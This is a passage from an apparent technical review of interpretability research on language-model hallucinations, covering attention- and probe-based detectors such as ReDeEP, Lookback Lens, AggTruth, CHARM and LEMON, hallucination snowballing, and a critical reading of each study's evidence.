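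The shift is small when the passage is noisy, which is where it would be most useful. The noisy passage had lowered LLaMA's score by almost 16 points, and switching off the passage neurons recovered 1.3 of them. That gain may be due to chance, because the test set appears to be small. All but one of the exact-match scores for Natural Questions are multiples of 1/116, which suggests about 116 questions, so one more correct answer would add about 0.9 points.

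The neuron labels are also doubtful. If memory neurons only promoted the model's own answer, switching them off should have helped the model follow a gold passage, but accuracy fell, so they probably have other functions too. The selection method compares prompts with and without a passage, so it can also pick up neurons that respond to long prompts or to a particular layout. Switching off an equal number of randomly chosen neurons would show how much of each loss comes from general damage to the model, but the paper reports no such control.

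Irrelevant passages also change where attention goes. In *AttnComp*, Luo, Cao and Luo (2025) paired questions from HotpotQA and PopQA with four sets of 20 documents. Three sets were search results ranked 1–20, 41–60 and 81–100, and the fourth was chosen at random from Wikipedia. They measured attention from the question to the first token of the input in 16 heads of layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This attention was fairly stable across the three sets of search results and rose substantially with the random documents, which fits the first token's role as an attention sink.

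Luo and colleagues suggest that attention to the first token could help estimate whether search results are relevant. However, documents ranked 81–100 produced attention to the first token similar to that for the top documents, even though they are presumably much less likely to contain the answer. The signal may therefore show whether a document is on the right subject, but not whether it contains the answer. Luo and colleagues also found that when none of the documents were relevant, some still received high attention. They had to train the model further before it reliably directed attention away from irrelevant documents.

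Irrelevant text seems to do less harm when relevant text accompanies it. Luo and colleagues gave questions from five datasets to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, a model built for long inputs. Its average accuracy was 24.3% without documents, 39.2% with the top five search results, 41.4% with the top ten and 43.4% with all 100. Most of the 100 documents were probably irrelevant, but the model gained more correct answers than it lost when they were added. The noisy-passage results come from a different model and different questions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

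### Answers that contradict a correct passage

Some answers contradict a relevant, correct passage. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) studied these using RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked the unsupported parts of model answers. The main experiments used LLaMA-2-Chat 7B. The paper defines two scores, calculates both for every token of the answer, and then averages each.

The external context score estimates how much a head contributes to the model's use of the passage. At each answer token $n$, it takes the 10% of passage tokens to which the head attends most, averages their final-layer hidden states, and compares the result with the hidden state of the answer token:

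$$E_n^{\ell,h}=\cos\left(\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{j\in I}x_j^{L},\;x_n^{L}\right)$$

Here $I$ is the set of most-attended passage tokens and $L$ is the final layer. A high value means the model generated something close in meaning to what the head attended to.

The parametric knowledge score measures how much an MLP changes the model's prediction. Sun, Zang and colleagues convert the hidden states before and after the MLP into probabilities over the vocabulary and calculate their Jensen-Shannon divergence:

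$$P_n^{\ell}=\mathrm{JSD}\left(q(x_n^{\text{mid},\ell}),\,q(x_n^{\ell})\right)$$

where $x_n^{\text{mid},\ell}$ is the hidden state after attention but before the MLP in layer $\ell$, and $q$ is the conversion into probabilities.

In 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, the external context score was higher on average for truthful answers than for hallucinated ones. The parametric knowledge score of the MLPs in the later layers was higher for hallucinated answers. Heads whose scores differed more also tended to copy more strongly, meaning that they raised the probability of the tokens they attended to (correlation 0.41).

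Sun, Zang and colleagues propose that hallucinations occur when information collected by copying heads gets lost and MLPs in later layers add too much parametric knowledge. They call these MLPs Knowledge FFNs, after "feed-forward network", another name for an MLP.

For each hallucinated statement, they took the part of the passage that received the most attention and asked GPT-4o whether it showed that the statement was wrong. GPT-4o judged that it did in 77.5% of cases. In most of these errors, the model attended to text that could have corrected it but didn't use that text to avoid the error. They suggest that other attention heads may suppress the copied information, but they didn't test this. Applying the same check to truthful answers would show whether attention to the relevant text is lower when the model hallucinates.

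To test for a causal effect, Sun, Zang and colleagues replaced the attention scores of the 32 strongest copying heads with random noise. In a separate test, they multiplied the outputs of the five MLPs most closely related to hallucination by ten. As controls, they did the same to other heads in the same layers and to MLPs in neighbouring layers. Both changes made truthful answers less probable, and the effect was significantly larger for the chosen components than for the controls. They report the effect sizes only in a plot.

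These controls make general damage a less likely explanation. But the experiments measured only how well the model could reproduce truthful answers, so they don't show that the same components caused the hallucinated ones. A tenfold increase is also far outside an MLP's normal range. Sun, Zang and colleagues came closer to a direct test with a method called AARF (Add Attention Reduce FFN). When a token's hallucination score exceeds a threshold, AARF strengthens the copying heads and weakens the chosen MLPs. GPT-4o compared the resulting answers with the originals, and from its judgments the researchers concluded that AARF reduces hallucinations "to a certain extent".

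The name "parametric knowledge score" is too specific for what the formula measures. Jensen-Shannon divergence doesn't capture the direction of a change, so an MLP that corrects an error can score as high as one that introduces it. An MLP can also score high by processing information that attention has just brought in from the passage.

Another result in the paper supports this reading. Sun, Zang and colleagues selected truthful answers that the model could also give without the passage. The model had the relevant fact in its weights, yet the parametric knowledge score was lower for these answers than for hallucinated ones. If the passage has already led the model to the right answer and parametric knowledge agrees, the MLPs have little left to change. The score may therefore reflect how much the prediction changes late in the model more than how much the model uses its parametric knowledge.

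ReDeEP detects hallucinations by adding up the parametric knowledge scores of the chosen MLPs and subtracting the external context scores of the copying heads, with a weight for each kind of score. One version works token by token and the other compares larger chunks of text. The table gives the AUROC of both versions and of the best existing method in each test. Dolly (AC) is a second collection of answers with accurate passages.

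| Model and dataset | Best existing method | ReDeEP, tokens | ReDeEP, chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B, RAGTruth | 0.729 | 0.733 | 0.746 |
| LLaMA-2 13B, RAGTruth | 0.809 | 0.818 | 0.824 |
| LLaMA-3 8B, RAGTruth | 0.709 | 0.752 | 0.729 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, Dolly (AC) | 0.711 | 0.688 | 0.795 |
| LLaMA-2 13B, Dolly (AC) | 0.721 | 0.723 | 0.842 |
| LLaMA-3 8B, Dolly (AC) | 0.704 | 0.670 | 0.735 |

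ReDeEP's gains on RAGTruth are small for both LLaMA-2 models, and its token version did worse than the best existing method in two of the three tests on Dolly. The chunk version did better there, but it measures similarity with a separate text-comparison model instead of the tested model's hidden states, so its success is weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism. ReDeEP detects answers that depart from the passage, and all the passages in these tests were accurate. If a passage were false and the model followed it, both scores might look the same as they do for a truthful answer.

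ReDeEP links hallucination to overactive parametric knowledge, while Wadhwa and colleagues found that models hardly use this knowledge when they have a passage. Both findings could hold, since a model might rely on the passage most of the time and still hallucinate when it doesn't. Wadhwa and colleagues averaged over short prompts in which the passage stated the answer plainly, whereas ReDeEP examined the cases that went wrong in RAGTruth, which includes summaries and longer answers.

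### Predicting which source the model used

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained probes to predict whether an answer came from the prompt or from parametric knowledge. Such a probe needs examples with a known source, and they generated these from Wikipedia passages as follows:

1. Choose a name in the passage and ask the model for it in three different ways without the passage.
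2. If the model gives the name at least once, remove every mention of it from the passage. The model then has to recall the name from its weights.
3. If the model never gives the name, leave it in the passage and remove a different name. The model then has to read the answer from the prompt.
4. Let the model complete a sentence that calls for the name, and record its hidden states.

This produced between 24,000 and 27,000 examples for each of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. A linear probe that combined information from all layers reached a macro-F1 of 0.91 to 0.92 at the first generated token and 0.94 to 0.96 at the last token of the name. Macro-F1 is a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1 that counts both classes equally. The probe relied mainly on the middle and upper-middle layers.

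Text classifiers without access to the hidden states scored between 0.65 and 0.68, so the wording of the passages reveals some of the answer but not most of it.

The probe also worked on two sets of ordinary questions, with accuracies from 0.94 to almost 1. However, one set always included a passage and the other never did, so a probe that only detected whether a passage was present would have scored perfectly. Brink and colleagues therefore paired questions the model could answer unaided with irrelevant passages, and the probe still attributed 92% of the answers to parametric knowledge.

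The training data had a similar problem. The names drawn from parametric knowledge were all familiar to the model, while those drawn from the prompt were apparently all unfamiliar, so the probe could have learned to detect familiarity. To check this, Brink and colleagues used questions that the model could answer from either source. The probe attributed 87.1% of these answers to the passage, which a probe for familiarity would not do. No one knows which source the model used for these answers, so the figure can't confirm that the probe was right.

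In a harder test, the passage contained the correct answer, but in an unrelated context. The linear probe's score fell to 0.724, and a more complex probe's score fell to 0.541, close to guessing. Both probes seem to respond partly to whether the words of the answer occur in the prompt, even when the passage gives no reason to choose them. A real search result could easily contain the correct name in an unrelated context.

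Brink and colleagues then compared the predicted source with the correctness of the answer. When the model needed its parametric knowledge but the probe indicated that it had used an irrelevant passage, errors were up to about 70% more frequent than when it had used the right source. When the model needed the passage but used parametric knowledge, errors were about 30% more frequent. These are associations, since Brink and colleagues didn't change the source and observe the result.

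Many answers were wrong even though the probe indicated the right source. A model can use the correct passage but pick the wrong name from it, or recall a false association from its weights when the prompt contains nothing useful. If the Kentucky passage mentioned a second highway, a probe could correctly indicate that the model took "70" from the passage even though the answer was false.

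## The answer's own words as a source of evidence

The last token of an answer can attend to both the question and the rest of the answer. A probe that classifies answers as true or false may therefore use information about how the answer fits the question, or only signs in the answer itself. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* investigates which of these probes rely on in 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Six are base models, four are instruction-tuned, and two specialise in reasoning. The models generated their own answers to questions from PopQA, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions. The researchers used 2,000 examples from each dataset to train the probes and another 2,000 to test them.

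### Two peaks in the saliency scores

The researchers first computed saliency scores for the flow of information from the exact question tokens to the exact answer tokens, using the probe's classification error as the loss. The scores therefore estimate how much each attention weight affects how the probe classifies an answer, not what the model writes.

In Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B, the distribution of the scores had two peaks, one near zero and one much higher. The researchers took this as a sign of two routes: a question-anchored route, where the probe's output depends on information from the question, and an answer-anchored route, where it doesn't.

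The two peaks could have another cause. Saliency scores shrink when the target already has a high probability, and here the target is the correct label. The peak near zero may therefore contain answers that the probe classified correctly and confidently, whether or not it used the question.

### Blocking, replacing and removing the question

In the main test, the researchers used attention knockout to block all later tokens from attending to the exact question tokens. They labelled a case question-anchored if the probe's verdict flipped, and answer-anchored if it didn't. The label applies to a pairing of answer and probe, so the same answer might get a different label with a probe at another layer.

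Blocking changed the probe's probabilities substantially in the question-anchored group and hardly at all in the answer-anchored group. Part of this difference comes from the grouping itself, because the researchers sorted cases by whether the verdict flipped. Suppose a probe gives every answer a 90% chance of being true, and blocking lowers this by 0 to 80 percentage points, with all values equally likely. With a threshold of 50%, the probability drops by an average of 60 points when the verdict flips and 20 points when it doesn't, even though the answers are all of one kind.

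In this example, the answers that don't flip still change by 20 points on average. The much smaller change in the real answer-anchored group suggests that many verdicts are unaffected. A histogram of the individual changes would show this more clearly than two averages. Blocking random question tokens had a much smaller effect, similar in both groups.

Next, they patched in the subject of another question, which should make each originally correct answer false. The verdict changed significantly more often in the question-anchored group. Replacing random tokens had less effect in both groups, so the changes are unlikely to have come from general disruption to the text.

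In the last test, the model ran on the answer alone, with the question deleted. The probe's probabilities again changed substantially for question-anchored cases and stayed nearly the same for answer-anchored ones. This test adds the most to the first because it also removes the rest of the question and doesn't interfere with attention. It also shows that the information in the answer-anchored cases comes from the answer itself, since nothing else remains.

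### What a default verdict could explain

None of the three tests rules out a simpler explanation, that a probe without information about the question might classify almost every answer as false. Suppose a model gives 50 correct and 50 false answers, and the probe initially classifies 80% of each correctly. If blocking the question makes the probe classify every answer as false, the cases divide as follows.

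| | First verdict "true": flips, so question-anchored | First verdict "false": doesn't flip, so answer-anchored |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 40 | 10 |
| False answers | 10 | 40 |

The other tests would then agree with the first even if there were no separate routes. Replacing the subject could change the verdict on the 40 correct question-anchored answers from "true" to "false", but the verdict on the 10 correct answer-anchored ones is already "false", so it should stay the same. Deleting the question would also change the verdict only in the first group.

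This is an extreme case, and the real probes may behave differently. But the published results don't report flips from "true" to "false" separately from flips in the other direction. Comparing only answers with the same initial verdict would show whether the probes behave this way.

### Knowledge and the two routes

Question-anchored answers were correct significantly more often than answer-anchored ones. In PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, they also tended to concern more popular people and things. When asked separately whether they could answer each question with high confidence, the models replied "yes" more often for questions with question-anchored answers. The researchers conclude that models mostly use the question-anchored route when they have the relevant knowledge and the answer-anchored route when they don't.

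This agrees with Cheang and colleagues' finding that most wrong answers depend only weakly on the subject. But a default verdict of "false" would also produce higher accuracy among question-anchored answers. In the table above, 80% of them are correct, compared with 20% of the answer-anchored ones. This gap could in turn explain the differences in popularity and confidence, because models answer more accurately about well-known subjects. An answer labelled question-anchored can also be false, since associated hallucinations can depend strongly on the question too.

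The researchers then trained a second set of probes to predict the route from the hidden states of runs without blocking. The table gives the AUROC of these probes.

| Dataset | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| HotpotQA | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Natural Questions | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

They call this self-awareness and use it to build two detectors. The name is too strong, because these probes don't show that the model itself uses the information. The second probe may also do well partly by estimating how close the first one was to its threshold, since both read the same kind of hidden state and verdicts near the threshold flip more readily.

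### What an answer alone can reveal

Some signs of error can be detected without factual knowledge. An answer may be hedged, too long or self-contradictory. Namjoo and colleagues used wording alone to separate hallucinated from correct answers in HaluEval almost perfectly. The model may also process an unfamiliar or implausible name differently from a well-known one.

An answer can also repeat the question. One of the examples given to GPT-4o for finding the exact answer tokens is "The telephone was invented by Thomas Edison in the 19th century". Even with the question deleted, this sentence makes a complete claim that a model could compare with what it learned in training. The probe's verdict could then depend on factual knowledge about the telephone, although the study would label the case answer-anchored. If the model had written only "Thomas Edison", deleting the question would leave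 the probe with just the name.

A name alone can't show whether an answer is true. "Columbia" is the right answer for the capital of South Carolina but the wrong one for the capital of Ohio, and a probe that receives only this word must give the same output in both cases. The probe can still do better than chance if the model tends to produce certain names when it is guessing, because those names then correlate with errors.

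The study excludes refusals, which removes the most obvious sign in the wording. Probes at the end of the exact answer also gave consistent results. The hidden state there can't reflect anything written afterwards, but it can reflect a hedge before the answer. The study didn't test separately for wording, unfamiliar names and repetition of the question, so the source of the answer-anchored signal remains unknown. Cutting each answer down to its exact tokens would remove most hedges and repetition. Pairing the same short answer with one question that makes it true and another that makes it false would remove differences between names.

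Both routes describe how a probe can classify a finished answer, not how the model produced it. A model may need the question to produce the name "Thomas Edison", even if a probe can later recognise the error without the question. An answer-anchored verdict is therefore not evidence that the model ignored the question.

### Attention sinks inside the answer

Attention provides another kind of evidence from the answer itself. Binkowski and colleagues built SinkProbe, a classifier that uses only the highest sink scores from each attention head. They compared it with six other attention-based methods on seven datasets and four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. SinkProbe had the highest AUROC in 23 of the 28 combinations of dataset and model, usually by a small margin.

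In Llama 3.2 3B, the two strongest sinks were usually in the prompt, but from the third onwards, sinks were increasingly likely to be in the generated answer. This shift was clearest for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. On Natural Questions and TruthfulQA, many of the lower-ranked sinks were still in the prompt.

SinkProbe improved noticeably when it used between two and five sinks per head. Binkowski and colleagues conclude that the later sinks, which often come from the answer, are crucial for detection. Their evidence doesn't quite establish this, because SinkProbe receives only the sorted scores, not the tokens they belong to, so the improvement could come from lower-ranked sinks that are still in the prompt. Training one detector on sinks in the prompt and another on sinks in the answer would show how much each contributes. The difference between datasets may also reflect length,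 since a multi-step maths solution contains more tokens that can act as sinks than a short factual answer.

The tokens were mostly punctuation, spaces, special markers and fixed wording that introduces an answer. SinkProbe therefore seems to respond more to how attention is distributed around the answer than to the names in it. Binkowski and colleagues suggest that sinks in the answer draw attention away from the prompt, which would connect sinks with Chuang and colleagues' lookback ratio. They add that a sink in the prompt doesn't show that the model is using the passage or the question.

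Some high scores near the end of an answer may not come from sinks. A token's sink score is the average attention it receives from itself and the tokens after it. Suppose a token attends to itself with a weight of 0.3 and no other token attends to it. Its score is 0.3 if it is the last token, but 0.003 if 99 tokens follow it. A full stop at the end of the answer could therefore rank highly even if no other token attends to it.

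### How an early error can shape later words

An answer's own words can also cause errors, because every later word depends on them. Zhang, Press and colleagues named this effect hallucination snowballing, and Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested it with ChatGPT and GPT-4. They wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions that are hard to answer without working through several steps:

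- whether a number is prime (it always was)
- whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college (none had)
- whether a series of flights connects two cities, given a list of 12 flights (it never did)

The models usually answered before giving any reasoning. The first token was "Yes" or "No" in 95.7% of GPT-4's replies and 98.4% of ChatGPT's. When the answer was wrong, the model went on to justify it. For example, GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime, then falsely claimed that it equals 13 × 745. Zhang and colleagues asked about each such claim separately in a new conversation, and counted it as snowballed if the model rejected it.

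| Questions | Model | Wrong answers | False claims the model later rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | ChatGPT | 68% | 37% |
| Prime numbers | GPT-4 | 75% | 93% |
| Senators | ChatGPT | 31% | 64% |
| Senators | GPT-4 | 87% | 74% |
| Flights | ChatGPT | 82% | 97% |
| Flights | GPT-4 | 88% | 94% |

The paper gives averages of 67% for ChatGPT and 87% for GPT-4. Its figure for ChatGPT on senators is 68.6%, but its counts, 98 of 153, give 64%. Either way, the models often supported an earlier answer with claims that they rejected when given the claims alone.

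In the check on prime numbers, every number was prime, so the right reply to questions like "Is 9677 divisible by 13?" was always no. A model that tends to say no would pass without knowing anything about factors, and GPT-4 also wrongly answered "No" to most of the original questions. A control that asked about true factors would show how much this tendency affects the results. The tendency can't explain the flight results, where the models wrongly said yes when asked about the whole route and then said no when asked about one of its flights.

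Zhang and colleagues then asked the models to think step by step, which delays the final answer. The average error rate fell from 60% to 9% for ChatGPT and from 83% to 4% for GPT-4. This suggests that answering too early caused most of the errors, though the extra steps also give a model more computation to solve the problem. GPT-4 still made 58 errors, and in 55 of them it later rejected a claim it had made along the way. Choosing words more randomly barely changed the results.

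Snowballing could also come from association. Sun and colleagues, who studied how words in a prompt trigger errors, attribute it to repeated wrong statements strengthening the link between the text so far and a false output. This explanation doesn't require the model to have any tendency to stay consistent with its first answer.

Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, tested how a model's first error affects the rest of its answer. They collected 111 answers from three models to questions in SimpleQA. In each, the model had stated a wrong fact and then based at least one further claim on it. When they replaced the wrong fact with the correct one and let the model continue from there, the share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%, while the continuations stayed about the same length.

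Replacing the first error with a different wrong fact worked about as well as correcting it. Among the 97 answers that the model continued in both conditions, 45% had a later error after the correct fact and 39% after the new wrong one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When Sadi and colleagues asked the questions again without the earlier answer, the models were right on only 2 of 111, so on nearly all of these questions the first error can't have led them away from facts they knew. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, had chosen claims that a model could more easily check.

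The way Sadi and colleagues selected the answers may explain much of the fall from 92.5%. They kept only answers in which further claims built on the error, so nearly all the originals contained later errors. They did not select the new continuations this way, so these would probably contain fewer errors even if replacing the fact had no effect. Sampling several new continuations from the original wrong fact would provide a fairer baseline.

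*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examines the point where a model settles on an answer, using nine Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. In 16% to 47% of their hallucinated outputs, depending on the model, the correct answer still had a probability of at least 0.2 at that point. The paper's subtitle describes this as knowing the answer, but a model guessing between five equally likely names would also assign each one a probability of 0.2.

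Errors also cluster in longer texts. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) compares how often an unsupported claim follows another unsupported claim with how often one follows a supported claim. The ratio of the first rate to the second rose from 1.28 to 2.85 as Qwen3 models increased in size from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Some of the clustering occurs because a model knows less about some topics than others, so its answers on those topics are full of errors. In answers with both supported and unsupported claims, the ratio was lower, from 1.08 to 1.71, but still reliably above 1.

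Restricting the comparison to mixed answers makes clustering harder to find. For example, if an answer contains only one unsupported claim, no unsupported claim can follow it. A ratio above 1 is therefore good evidence that errors occur close together, but not that one causes the next, because neighbouring sentences often concern the same detail, such as a person's education, and the model may know little about it.

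Deep-research agents, which search for sources and write long reports, show a similar pattern. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) links a later error to an earlier one if the earlier claim implies it or the agent acted on that claim. For the systems from Google and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that led to others occurred in the first third of the work. An open-source system had fewer such early errors, and over 40% of its errors came late. An early error has more text after it to cause others in, so some of these errors would cluster at the start even if early and late errors were equally likely to spread.

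## Using attention to detect and reduce fabricated answers

If one error leads to others, it helps to catch it while the model is still generating text. Attention weights are useful for this because the model already computes them for every token. A detector has to learn which attention patterns accompany fabricated text.

### Building a detector: Lookback Lens

Chuang and colleagues built Lookback Lens for cases where the passage contains the right facts but the model writes something the passage doesn't support. Their procedure has five steps.

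1. Choose the segments. Lookback Lens compares attention to the prompt with attention to the answer so far. For factual questions without a passage, Mi, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Logical Consistency as a Bridge*, adapt the idea to four segments: the system prompt, the question, the wording that introduces the answer, and the answer so far.
2. Collect and label answers. LLaMA-2-7B-Chat summarised 1,000 news articles from the CNN/DM dataset and answered 2,655 Natural Questions with documents in the prompt. GPT-4o marked the unsupported parts. By its count, 49.6% of the summaries and 67.8% of the answers were correct. On 70 summaries, its labels agreed with human judgment 97% of the time.
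3. Compute the features. Each of the model's 1,024 heads has a lookback ratio at each token. Averaging the ratios over a stretch of text gives a vector $\bar v$ of 1,024 numbers.
4. Train a classifier. Logistic regression learns one weight per head and estimates the probability that the text is supported as $\sigma(w^\top\bar v+b)$, where $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1.
5. Test the classifier on new answers from the same task, then on a different task.

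Chuang and colleagues tested detection on the exact spans that GPT-4o had marked and on every window of eight tokens, counting a window as hallucinated if it contained any unsupported token. Only windows are practical during generation, because nobody knows in advance where the unsupported words will be. The table compares the AUROC of Lookback Lens with that of a probe on the hidden states of layer 28.

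| Training task → test task | Lookback Lens, marked spans | Probe, marked spans | Lookback Lens, windows | Probe, windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions → questions | 0.912 | 0.914 | 0.871 | 0.973 |
| Summaries → summaries | 0.888 | 0.833 | 0.853 | 0.952 |
| Questions → summaries | 0.853 | 0.836 | 0.661 | 0.577 |
| Summaries → questions | 0.820 | 0.847 | 0.660 | 0.588 |

Scores were lowest on the most realistic test, which used windows from a new task. Lookback Lens did better than the probe on this test, but its score of 0.66 was far below the 0.85 with marked spans.

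The high window scores within a task may be inflated. Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection*, re-split the same data so that no text appeared in both the training and test sets. On their split, Lookback Lens scored 0.708 on questions and 0.719 on summaries, and a probe on layer 24 scored 0.730 and 0.713. They classified single tokens instead of windows, which probably accounts for part of the difference. But if some texts appeared in both sets of the original split, a probe with thousands of inputs could have learned to recognise them.

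According to the classifier's weights, more attention to the prompt (a higher lookback ratio) went with supported text in some heads and unsupported text in others. When the classifier was trained on question answering and tested on summaries with marked spans, the 100 heads with the largest absolute weights reached an AUROC of 0.828, compared with 0.754 for the 100 most positive heads and 0.744 for the 100 most negative. Chuang and colleagues suggest that some heads connect the answer to the passage while others keep the answer consistent with itself.

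### From detection to guided decoding

Chuang and colleagues also used the detector to choose what the model writes. The model samples eight continuations of eight tokens each, the detector scores them, and the model continues from the one with the highest score. The detector can't choose between individual next tokens because the model computes its attention weights before it picks a token, so all candidates share the same weights.

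The detector was trained on CNN/DM and tested on XSum, another set of news articles to summarise. Using it to choose between sampled continuations raised the share of summaries that GPT-4o judged correct from 49.0% to 58.6%, out of 1,000. On Natural Questions, accuracy rose from 71.2% to 74.2%. Sampling alone doesn't explain the result on XSum, since choosing with a hidden-state probe instead left accuracy at 47.5 to 48.9%, depending on the layer. GPT-4o also labelled the training data, so the detector may partly have learned what GPT-4o tends to label correct. This problem doesn't affect the gain on Natural Questions, where outputs were checked for a known correct answer.

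An entailment model, which judges from the text alone whether one passage supports another, did just as well as Lookback Lens, raising accuracy to 59.0% on XSum and 74.2% on Natural Questions. The advantage of Lookback Lens is that it needs only about a thousand labelled answers, compared with the roughly 731,000 examples used to train the entailment model. Neither detector can help if all eight continuations are wrong.

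Moving the detector to LLaMA-2-13B-Chat required an extra step because that model has 1,600 attention heads, more than the 7B model. Chuang and colleagues ran both models on the same text and fitted a linear regression that predicts the 7B model's ratios from those of the 13B model, which required no newly labeled answers. When trained and tested on Natural Questions with marked spans, the transferred detector scored 0.806, compared with 0.933 for one trained on the 13B model itself. Guided decoding with the transferred detector raised the 13B model's accuracy on XSum by 3.2 points, a third of the gain for the 7B model, but brought no significant improvement when both the task and the model changed.

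### What later detectors add

Lookback Lens treats the whole prompt as one segment, so a longer instruction changes the ratio even if the passage stays the same. In *AggTruth*, Matys, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) use only the attention each head gives to the passage. The simplest of their four versions, which they recommend as the default, adds up these weights. They also describe each token with the attention weights from the next step, which are the first to depend on the token the model picked.

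When trained on CNN/DM summaries from LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and tested on Natural Questions, AggTruth scored 0.660, while a retrained Lookback Lens scored 0.521. On HotpotQA, AggTruth scored 0.724 and Lookback Lens scored 0.523. The retrained Lookback Lens used a different prompt from the original, which may have contributed to its poor results.

AggTruth's advantage in the opposite direction is less certain. After training on Natural Questions, it scored 0.670 on XSum, compared with 0.643 for Lookback Lens. But the 0.670 score used about half of the heads, and Matys and colleagues chose the head-selection method that gave the best results on the test sets. With all heads, AggTruth scored 0.582 on XSum. Head selection hardly affected its results in the other direction.

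Both methods reduce each head's attention to one number per token, which discards information about where in the passage the attention went. Frasca and colleagues keep this information by turning the input into a graph. Each token is a node, and an edge connects two tokens if the attention weight between them is above 0.05 in at least one head. A neural network called CHARM then updates each node by combining information from the tokens it attended to. Frasca and colleagues prove that CHARM can approximate the lookback ratio, so it can learn anything a classifier on those ratios can.

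The extra flexibility brought small gains. On single tokens, CHARM scored 0.748 on Natural Questions and 0.754 on CNN/DM, compared with 0.719 and 0.744 for a carefully tuned Lookback Lens. Adding hidden states to the graph lowered its scores on both datasets, but raised its AUROC from 0.765 to 0.808 on mathematics problems, which had no passage. Attention may therefore be enough to detect a departure from a passage, while other errors require more information.

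Hajji and colleagues also argue that different errors need different detectors. They separate intrinsic hallucinations, which conflict with the input, from extrinsic ones, which training data doesn't support. Their method modifies RAUQ, an existing algorithm that calculates a confidence $c_t$ for each token:

$$c_t=\alpha p_t+(1-\alpha)\,a_t\,c_{t-1}$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability of the token, $a_t$ is an attention weight, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. RAUQ uses attention to the previous token for $a_t$. Hajji and colleagues replace it with the average attention to all input tokens, so that low attention to the input lowers the confidence.

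On passages that contradict themselves, where the correct response is to say that the question has no answer, the modified RAUQ had an AUROC of 0.722 for Qwen2.5-7B and the original had 0.709. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much they differ in meaning, scored 0.469. Semantic entropy did best on extrinsic hallucinations, where a model that lacks a fact tends to give different answers each time. A contradictory passage can instead lead the model to the same wrong answer repeatedly.

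However, attention to the input probably doesn't explain the result on contradictory passages. The average weight on 300 input tokens can't exceed 1/300. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the token has a probability of 0.8, the probability term is 0.4 and the attention term is at most 0.0017. The score depends almost entirely on token probabilities, unless a token is very improbable. The score may also depend on answer length. If the calculation starts with $c_1=p_1$, every later token adds about $-\ln\alpha$ to the total uncertainty. After averaging over tokens, this adds 0.35 for a two-token answer and 0.62 for a ten-token answer. Setting $a_t$ to zero would show how much attention contributes.

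LEMON, by Bar-Shalom and colleagues, is a detector meant to work on models it wasn't trained on. The order of attention heads within a layer is arbitrary, because swapping two heads along with their parameters doesn't change the model's output. LEMON therefore applies the same learned operations to every head and combines the results in a way that doesn't depend on their order. Like CHARM, it uses an attention graph, but it adds the probability of each token.

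Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained LEMON on five models and tested it on a sixth, repeating this until each of the six had been the test model. On RAGTruth, LEMON averaged 0.694. Token probability alone scored 0.598, and Lookback Lens, CHARM and a hidden-state probe were all close to 0.5. Removing the probabilities from LEMON lowered its score to 0.656, and removing the attention graph lowered it to 0.645, so each adds information the other lacks.

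The six models came in three pairs, each from the same developer. When LLaMA-2-7B was the test model, for example, LLaMA-2-13B was still in the training set. A harder test used ten other models and two new datasets without passages. LEMON averaged 0.677 and token probability 0.538, though each test set had at most 100 answers. Token probability did better on Phi-4-mini, scoring 0.597 to LEMON's 0.551.

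### Using the two routes to improve a probe

The two detectors in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* start from the probability $\pi$ that a case is question-anchored (the probe's prediction depends on the question) rather than answer-anchored (it doesn't). A second probe estimates $\pi$.

The mixture of probes trains one probe on question-anchored cases and another on answer-anchored cases, then combines their estimates:

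$$p=\pi\,p_Q+(1-\pi)\,p_A$$

Pathway reweighting instead runs the model again on the finished answer with altered attention. It multiplies the weights from the exact answer tokens to the exact question tokens by $1+s$, where

$$s=\pi\,\alpha_Q-(1-\pi)\,\alpha_A$$

Training sets the positive numbers $\alpha_Q$ and $\alpha_A$ separately for each layer. If $\alpha_Q=0.5$, $\alpha_A=0.3$ and $\pi=0.8$, then $s=0.34$ and attention to the question increases by 34%. If $\pi$ is 0.2 instead, it decreases by 14%. The change affects only the detector's input, so the model's answer stays the same.

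For Llama-3-8B on Natural Questions, a plain probe had an AUROC of 0.702, the mixture 0.746 and reweighting 0.791. The mixture and reweighting also beat the plain probe on the other three datasets. Combining two ordinary probes gave 0.712, so most of the mixture's gain came from specialised training. Assigning cases to the specialised probes at random lowered the score to 0.666. The labels are therefore useful for detection, even if a simpler explanation, such as a probe's default verdict, accounts for some of the labels.

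The table lists one comparison per detector. The datasets, labels and units differ between rows, so only the two scores within a row can be compared.

| Detector | Task | Model | Baseline (AUROC) | Detector's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | Trained on questions, tested on summaries, windows | LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | Hidden-state probe (0.577) | 0.661 |
| AggTruth | Trained on summaries, tested on Natural Questions, windows | LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | Retrained Lookback Lens (0.521) | 0.660 |
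| CHARM | Natural Questions with documents, single tokens | LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | Tuned Lookback Lens (0.719) | 0.748 |
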